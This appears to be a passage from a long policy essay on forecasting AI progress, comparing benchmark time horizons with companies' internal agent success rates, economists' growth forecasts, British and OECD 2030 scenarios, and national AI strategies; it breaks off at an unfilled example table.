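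The forecasters were also self-selected, and AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Of the 73% who had some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their good results in forecasting benchmarks don't show that AI researchers in general, or civil servants, would have done as well.

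Many forecasters grade their own forecasts. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, chose how to grade it and did the grading. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that its researcher Eli Lifland also decided the outcomes and scoring method for the AI Digest survey, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Three colleagues who gave their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. AI systems also helped to judge claims about AI capabilities. Cotra scored the ten tasks with help from two AI models, and Claude did most of the analysis for the March scorecard of "Situational Awareness". These people were open about their methods and reported embarrassing errors, but an outside grader would still be better, especially for questions such as the one about the mathematics paper.

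Another weakness is that people sometimes grade a forecast against a newer forecast, before the outcome is known. In 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for an AI slightly stronger than an Automated Coder, but Lifland preferred 2030. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that 2030 looked more right. By November, the whole project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Within three months, the forecast that looked more accurate had changed from 2030 to December 2028, though none of these systems yet existed.

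Forecasts of extreme events are even harder to score. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, a 5% chance that AI would beat the best human experts in every field, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. If the loss of control doesn't happen, her Brier score for that forecast will be 0.000025, which is nearly perfect. Someone who thought it ten times as likely, at 5%, would score 0.0025, which is almost as good. It would take many similar years to tell which forecaster was more accurate, and no more forecasts could be scored after an unrecoverable loss of control.

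Accuracy on short-range questions hasn't shown who is right about long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy so far and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to, which a one-year survey hardly tests.

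The longest test so far is the Olympiad question, which took three years to resolve. A forecast made now for the end of 2030 covers four years, so an error in the assumed pace has longer to build up. If progress runs 30–50% faster than a forecaster assumes, as Cotra found for the ten tasks, the forecast will be too low by 1.2 to 2 years' worth of progress at the assumed pace.

The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance.

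## Why test scores and useful work can diverge

A forecaster could predict the next four years of test scores exactly and still be wrong about how much useful work AI will do. Some of the best evidence comes from figures that OpenAI and Google recently published on how well AI agents handle tasks from the companies' own staff. The agents did far worse than test scores would suggest.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

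Testing a model takes thousands of attempts, so test designers prefer tasks that a computer can score. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks therefore consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers. METR's researchers listed five systematic differences between their own tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

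A typical test task is to make a program pass a given set of checks, while making a sign-up page less confusing is closer to what an employer might ask for. To improve the sign-up page, someone has to find out what confuses people, decide what to change and persuade a colleague to agree, and nobody knows whether the change worked until customers have tried it.

Training favours the same kind of task that tests do, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. If models therefore improve fastest at the work that tests measure, test scores overstate both how good AI is at other work and how fast it is improving there.

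### What a 50% success rate is worth

The best-known time horizons are for 50% reliability, and whether an even chance of success is any use depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person a time t, checking the AI's attempt takes c, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task by hand. The expected time is

c + (1 − p)·t

so the AI saves time only if c is less than p·t. The table gives the expected time as a percentage of the time the task would take without AI.

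| Time needed to check the work | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 20% |
| A quarter of the task's length | 75% | 45% |
| Three-quarters of the task's length | 125% | 95% |

The first row applies to a programmer with good automatic checks, for whom even a 50% success rate halves the work. The third may apply to a lawyer who has to reread every case that an AI cites. For that lawyer, a 50% success rate creates more work than it saves, and an 80% rate saves very little. A model that has failed a task once often fails it again, so retrying is of limited use.

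This calculation assumes that the check catches every mistake. If it doesn't, the cost of the missed errors can outweigh any time saved.

### Judgement with and without an answer

For METR's November 2026 evaluations, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

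METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. But according to the same summary, METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful to METR. In that case, models have improved at designing evaluations, but not enough to save METR's staff any work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have no doubling time to extrapolate.

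Models also have trouble judging other people's plans. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. This produced 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers preferred one to the other. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been no better than guessing and was probably worse than human researchers.

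AI does much better when experiments can show whether a decision was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or person described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

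The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth of the average expert attempt.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, but only a few worked on each problem, and Opus 5.5 beat the best attempt from those few each time. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now would.

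The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because extra computing time brings diminishing gains. If an expert's score hardly rises in the last 20 hours, a slightly better researcher can reach it in half the time. The multiplier would matter to a company short of chips, while final scores would matter more to one that wanted the best possible result.

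Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model. The chance that improving research taste alone would sustain a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that skill on these eight problems carries over to research inside the leading companies. But they chose the problems themselves and designed them to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, whereas a research director may wait a year to find out whether a project was a good idea.

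### Inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate.

According to success rates published in November, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The rate varies widely by type of work. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. An average across such different work is of little use to someone deciding which tasks to give to agents.

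Naam compared the companies' figures with test results at 80% reliability. For matching models, the test-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon projected in *AI 2027* was more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam converted the test-based horizons from ECI scores rather than measuring them.

A second comparison in the same essay uses the best models available on 1 September. Their estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. They are about four times as large as the earlier ratios because they compare the strongest models from any company with the work of OpenAI's and Google's own models, so the earlier ratios are fairer.

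A curve like METR's can fit both the twelve-minute figure and the seemingly inconsistent finding that agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, if the curve is shallow, with a slope of about 0.4. Claude Opus 4.6 has the same slope on METR's own suite. On this curve, OpenAI's 50% horizon is a little over two hours.

This rough estimate helps in judging the three objections that Naam lists. One is that the ECI might not be the right measure, and the conversion from ECI scores to hours is shaky for the newest models. But METR's own estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't rely on the ECI, was about a working week at 50% reliability. If OpenAI's agents were running on a model of similar strength, the gap at that reliability is still nearly twentyfold.

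Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is confused or the necessary data don't exist. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as Claude Mythos Preview's, this would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would be if every task were possible, and the 33-fold gap at 80% could shrink to about sixfold. The 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, so impossible tasks would explain much less of the gap at 50%, which would still be more than tenfold.

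The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares different companies' models, but not the 33-fold gap. Anthropic's agents might still do better at real work than rival agents with similar test scores. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

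If the gap stayed constant, it would mostly mean a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 to 4.4 months, agents' performance on real work would lag their performance on tests by 18 to 22 months. A national plan could allow for that by setting later dates. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the test trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

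Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work. If researchers give a better agent harder problems, its success rate could stay flat while its ability rises. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are artificial, whereas the company's figures come from real work. To separate changes in ability from changes in task difficulty, OpenAI would need to keep a fixed sample of real tasks and give it to each new model.

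An agent that often fails on its own can still be a great help to someone who watches it. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), people had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This task's result is also easy to check, since anyone can time a program. But the study measures what a person and an AI achieve together, which is how most people use these systems, and by that measure the newer model was more useful.

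### Slow diffusion and the "normal technology" view

Even when AI is reliable, hospitals, offices and factories still have to adopt it. The best-known argument that this will be slow is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and organisations change to suit them. Faster progress in methods does little to speed up adoption.

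Safety is one of their main reasons. In high-stakes prediction, organisations mostly still use simple statistical methods, and modern ones such as transformers are absent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from the AI Futures Project, quotes their example of a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test a new tool for years, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration can require them to.

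This argument is strong for medicine and much weaker for software. A company doesn't need a regulator's permission to have an agent write code, and a mistake usually means lost time rather than a patient's death. AI companies can also use a new model before they release it. Slow adoption in sectors like medicine will therefore do little to delay AI's effect on AI research, although it may hold back overall economic growth.

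The comparison with electricity also assumes that firms have to reorganise around the new technology. Factory owners had to move their machines and redesign their buildings before electric motors made their factories much more productive. An AI agent that can use the same email, documents and software as an employee might require far fewer changes, depending on how reliable it is. A firm can give a dependable agent an existing job, but if the agent fails a fifth of the time, the firm has to reorganise so that someone checks its work.

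Revenue is the best evidence that adoption can be fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended 2025 with combined annualised revenue of $30 billion, nearly twice what forecasters had expected. Customers soon stop paying for a product they find useless. Still, that revenue is only about a thousandth of US GDP, and some of it came from firms that were trying AI out.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates forecasts of AI's progress from forecasts of its economic effects. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. Respondents first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then forecast it again, assuming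 slow, moderate or rapid AI progress to 2030, and estimated the probability of each.

The three scenarios closely resemble those that the expert panel LEAP used in 2025. This time the researchers asked for probabilities directly, so the answers can't be confused with vote shares. They also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and that a capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human.

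The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of day-long freelance programming jobs. METR's tests suggest that AI had passed that point by November 2026, but OpenAI's internal figures suggest it had not, since agents completed just under half of tasks that take two to four hours. Freelance programming is not the same as AI research, but two respondents could look at the same models today and disagree about which scenario they are in.

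The median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Respondents expected only a small fall in the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, about what an ageing population alone would cause. The economists' reasons for not predicting more included past growth rates, slow adoption, demographics and possible infrastructure shortages.

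In a rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. The experts surveyed attributed about half of the fall in participation to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs.

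Growth of 3.5% seems low for an economy in which machines can do most jobs better than people. The United States grew about that fast after the Second World War without such technology. Some economic models give much higher growth rates once AI can replace workers generally and help produce new ideas. Karger and colleagues cite one in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. The economists in the survey were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecasts, which were tightly clustered.

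Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed on how soon such AI would arrive. In an invented example, two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% if progress is rapid and 2.3% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. Two other economists both give rapid progress a 25% chance and agree on 2.3% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth if progress is rapid and the other 8%. Their forecasts are 2.5% and 3.7%. The second pair disagree more, and no improvement in forecasting AI capabilities would resolve their disagreement.

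Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary just as widely. Karger and colleagues' review includes one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth because he thinks most of the tasks it can help with are worth little or can't yet be automated reliably. Another study puts the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Over ten years, productivity would be 0.7% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 14% higher at the top of the other range. Both estimates start from the tasks AI might affect, and they differ largely over how many of those tasks firms will find worth automating.

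The early evidence on jobs is mixed too. One American study in the review found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found similar declines, but they had little to do with whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them. Employment in the most exposed American sectors has grown more slowly than in the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen.

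## How governments build scenarios for 2030

Governments can't wait for economists and forecasters to settle these disagreements. The British government and the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, have each written a set of quite different scenarios for 2030 instead of choosing one forecast.

### From uncertainties to stories

The first British set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The team used desk research and workshops to list 27 factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain, such as whether anyone would be able to download the best models. It grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Developments that were important but fairly certain, such as some further improvement in frontier models,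 formed the background to every scenario.

For each heading, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Under access, for example, a few big technology companies might control most AI, or start-ups and open models might flourish. Combining one outcome from each of the five headings gives 32 possible futures.

The team compared each outcome with every outcome under the other headings and discarded implausible combinations, a technique called morphological analysis. This reduced the 32 futures to 13. Experts voted for five that were diverse and interesting enough, and the team wrote each one up as a story leading from the present to 2030. More than 70 experts contributed at some stage.

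The experts were voting for variety, so they could reject even the most likely of the 32 futures because it resembled another. The 2026 edition has six headings, each scored from 1 to 5, so five scenarios can cover very few of the 15,625 possible combinations.

Both editions leave out any new policy from the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it would do in each scenario. For example, a plan to pay for retraining out of rising income-tax receipts might work in Augmented Growth, where AI makes workers more productive and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, tax receipts fall and welfare costs rise, so the money would run out when the need for retraining was greatest.

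Departments can also adapt the scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would be advanced and kept only the three scenarios with the most capable systems. The department then tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. This is reasonable if the health service's main problem is how to use AI well. But AI company valuations fall in 2028 in both scenarios the department dropped, and in one many start-ups collapse, which would matter to a hospital that relied on a start-up's software.

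### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Neither the OECD nor the British office says how likely its scenarios are. The British office argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Probabilities for these scenarios also would not add up to 100%, because the scenarios overlap and do not cover every possibility. The world could follow Slow Burn for a few years and then move into Take-Off, and the real future will probably mix elements of several scenarios.

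Governments could still give probabilities for simpler statements taken from the scenarios, such as "AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030". Karger and colleagues did something similar when they asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were.

Without probabilities, officials can't easily decide how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage in the Take-Off scenario but none in the others. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. An official who knows only that the safeguard helps in one scenario out of five can't tell whether to buy it.

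Readers may also assign their own probabilities without noticing. Someone who treats all the scenarios in a set as equally likely would give runaway progress a 20% chance after reading the British set and a 25% chance after reading the OECD's, which has four. They would give a complete stall a 25% chance based on the OECD's set and no chance based on the British one, which doesn't include it. These probabilities depend only on how each team divided up the possibilities.

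Sarma and colleagues defend planning without agreed probabilities, noting that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan although they disagree about how likely one is. They also argue that an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a particular policy would change that probability. Both points are fair, but they support having a plan more than they help decide how much to spend on it.

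### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD focuses on what AI will be able to do and rates it on nine indicators. A score of 5 means roughly human-level ability.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if it slows | 2030 if it continues | 2030 if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
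| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means an AI system's ability to check its own reasoning and calibrate its confidence. Even in the fastest trajectory, robots perform worse than people in most jobs.

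Each of the four trajectories has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots, because flying near the speed of sound was impractical. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate as new methods arrived. These examples can't show which trajectory AI will follow.

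The OECD interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They expected performance in line with the slowing and continuing trajectories, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. The pace in the cautiously optimistic projection matches the continuing trajectory, so it is at the upper end of what these specialists expected. The OECD's scenarios can't be used to test the projection's claims about jobs or institutions.

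To make the trajectories more concrete, the OECD projected METR's time horizon for software tasks at 50% reliability forward. It started from GPT-5's 137 minutes and assumed a doubling time of seven months.

| Trajectory | Assumption | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then no change | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
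| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The OECD counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so these appear to be 24-hour days. If so, 24 days is 576 hours of human work, or more than 14 working weeks. The OECD calls the 10% in the last row relatively arbitrary. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

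The OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. It used evidence up to October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note that in December METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours.

The other trajectories were also too slow. If the calculation starts in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, the OECD's assumptions give a horizon for November 2026 of about 8.5 hours if progress slows, 10 if it continues and 11 if it accelerates. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra that month was about 40 hours, which the accelerating path would not reach until autumn 2027. METR's estimate could be off by a factor of two, but even half of it would exceed all three projections. The projections were too low mainly because they were based on a seven-month doubling time, and the horizon has recently been doubling about twice as fast.

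The OECD points out that AI could still advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. At least for software, that plateau would be much higher than the one in the stalling trajectory. The time horizon doesn't show whether social skills or robots are also ahead of schedule.

### Five British futures

The British scenarios of June 2026 give much more space to the consequences of AI. The scores below come from the scenario narratives. A job displacement score of 5 means the greatest job losses.

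| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for example, has a 2 for access in an annex but a 3 in the narrative. The scores are also relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

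The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and speeds up sharply in Take-Off. Scenarios with the same trajectory can lead to very different societies. In Open Frontier, cheap models that anyone can download spread much further than AI does in Slow Burn. They help small firms compete, but also help criminals and hostile states attack computer systems faster than defenders can respond.

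In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, businesses adopt AI about as fast as people adopted smartphones in the 2010s, people still review its work, and a shortage of computing power limits how many jobs firms can automate. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a human one. Only half of the people it replaces find new jobs, and the lost spending cancels out most of the growth AI would otherwise have brought. In Take-Off, where AI is more capable, growth matches the post-war boom but unemployment rises above the level of a recession.

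Augmented Growth contains all four claims of the cautiously optimistic projection and gives a reason for each. Progress continues because developers keep enlarging and improving their models. AI does a large share of AI research, but shortages of computing power and good data prevent runaway progress. Law, custom and the same shortages keep people involved in most work. International safety standards give institutions some control.

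The scenario is rougher than its label, "cautiously optimistic", suggests. Governments agree on the standards only after dangerous incidents, compliance is partial, and many workers can't do their jobs when the AI fails. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, but the office warns that AI might later replace the workers it had helped.

The Augmented Growth scenario also comes close to breaking the rule against including British policy, because the countries that set the standards include the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. A minister would be wrong to read the scenario as what would happen without any effort by the British government.

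### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The GO-Science team had warned in the first edition that parts of it might soon date. The revision shows which parts did.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI no longer clearly disappoints; adoption cut from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability cut from 3 to 1; more on the benefits of open models |
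| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5, because mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety cut from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

The largest change is in what counts as slow progress. In 2023, the low end of the capability scale was AI that responds when prompted, under human oversight. By 2026, agents were already working alone for hours, so AI had passed the old minimum. At the new minimum, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The 2023 "Wild West" scenario scored 3 for capability with "moderately capable systems", while its successor scores 1 with much more capable ones.

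The most advanced scenario changed less than the least advanced one. In 2023 the most advanced scenario was an early form of AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals, and in 2026 it is AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. Officials in 2023 had already imagined something close to the current upper limit, but they set the lower limit far too low.

The British office added a cautiously optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities. The team had left largely favourable scenarios out of the first edition because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. The addition is therefore not evidence that officials had come to think a good outcome more likely.

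Part of the 2026 edition was out of date when it was published. Its introduction reports that the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, which is one doubling about every three months, but the evidence annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months.

The slow scenarios have the same problem. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days. But if METR's time horizon started at one working week in November 2026 and doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 475 hours, or 12 working weeks, by the end of 2028. The comparison is loose because METR's figure is for 50% reliability and the scenarios give no success rate. Even so, progress would have to slow almost immediately for AI to end up at the level these scenarios describe.

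AI has advanced even further in mathematics and computer science. The lowest capability score describes AI that supports scientific discovery but can't make breakthroughs on its own. Claude's work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 already exceeded that level.

Other parts of the slow scenarios fit 2026 well. AI still needs people to step in from time to time, as in Slow Burn, and OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of research tasks that take two to four hours. Adoption is also low. The British office reports that about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. The evidence therefore points to a mixture that none of the five scenarios describes, in which AI is ahead of the slow trajectory on checkable work but businesses still make limited use of it.

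### What each method can tell a government

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting AGI. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers then checked every reference, because some of the papers in the drafts did not exist.)

Surveys show how widely experts disagree and which way opinion is moving. But an analysis of a small set of past predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. If that habit persists, the dates in surveys may reflect it more than they reflect the prospects for AI.

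Prediction platforms react faster. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Their weakness is that questions must be narrow enough for someone to judge the answer, which tends to make the target easier and the forecast date earlier.

Models based on computing power make their assumptions explicit. Ajeya Cotra built the best known one in 2020. It estimates when enough computing power will be available to match reference points such as the capacity of the human brain, and its median estimate was about 2050. Later analyses using newer data in such models arrive at about 2030, and readers can see which inputs changed the date.

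Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across all these methods as stronger evidence than any one method could provide. This is true only to the extent that the methods are independent, but the forecasters using them all react to the same new AI systems.

Scenarios are better than trend lines for exploring sudden breaks and knock-on effects. Sarma and colleagues would make some use of science fiction, which explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. A forecaster extending a trend line would never have thought that a shortage of chips could protect office jobs, as it does in Augmented Growth. On the other hand, a quick check against METR's trend would have exposed the problem with the slowdown in Slow Burn. A government that uses both methods can check each against the other.

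A scenario's assumptions can determine the advice drawn from it. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a date would change under a different level of investment or a new international agreement. Their own review, however, largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue and doesn't develop a scenario in which they stagnate.

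They also warn that even yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review of the evidence, needed two updates within ten months of its January 2025 edition. The first British set of scenarios is dated January 2024, and the second came out 29 months later.

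## How far a national strategy can rest on a middle projection

A government must pass a single budget even if it considers five scenarios. It has to order computing equipment, hire testers and set school curricula before anyone knows how fast AI will improve. Officials seldom state the rate of progress they expect when they make these decisions, but readers can often infer it from their targets.

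### What four national plans assume

In *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the US government describes a race for global dominance and expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards. Its plan of July 2025 aims to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. Having the largest ecosystem brings that much influence only if AI keeps improving steadily for years. Rivals could match the best American models with fewer chips if progress stalled, and if progress accelerated sharply, keeping control of the resulting systems would matter more than building them first.

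The administration has since added safety measures. In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 29 September he signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), alongside an accord with the industry. On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

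A window that opens 30 days before release opens late if the main danger comes from what a company does with a model internally. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a 30-day window before the announcement would have opened 12 days after they started. The arrangement suits risks from AI products, but it would do little about AI that speeds up AI research before anyone outside the company has seen it.

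In January 2025 the British government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, or about 1.8× a year. If world capacity grew 64-fold in the same five years, as Epoch AI's projection implies, a twentyfold expansion would still leave Britain's public share of that capacity about two-thirds smaller. British researchers could manage with the smaller share if progress slowed or small models were enough for their work, but they would struggle if they needed to study systems near the frontier.

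Britain's Government Office for Science, which does not set policy, expects AI to become the main source of the country's continued productivity growth. A budget that relied on this growth would fall short if firms adopted AI slowly, even if the models improved on schedule. The office also warns that AI could do serious and possibly existential harm if governments don't intervene.

The European Union's problem is scale. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans to spend about €30 billion on seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", according to the news agency Xinhua. Together they would cost about as much as the single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. If AI keeps advancing, the European centres will mostly run models from elsewhere or train smaller ones. If progress slowed, they would stay competitive for longer,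 so a slowdown would probably hurt this plan the least of the four.

China's State Council, in its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets make sense only if agents become reliable enough for most organisations to want them. If they don't, officials may report high adoption of tools that hardly anyone uses. If AI progress runs away, the same targets would put poorly understood systems into nearly every part of the economy. By November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and China's economic planning agency had promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

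### An invented example

A government should not necessarily plan for steady progress, even though it may well be the most likely future. Suppose a government must choose between a plan designed for steady progress and a hedged plan, which spends more on safeguards and keeps some money in reserve. The table shows the loss from each plan in billions of pounds, using made-up numbers.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress |
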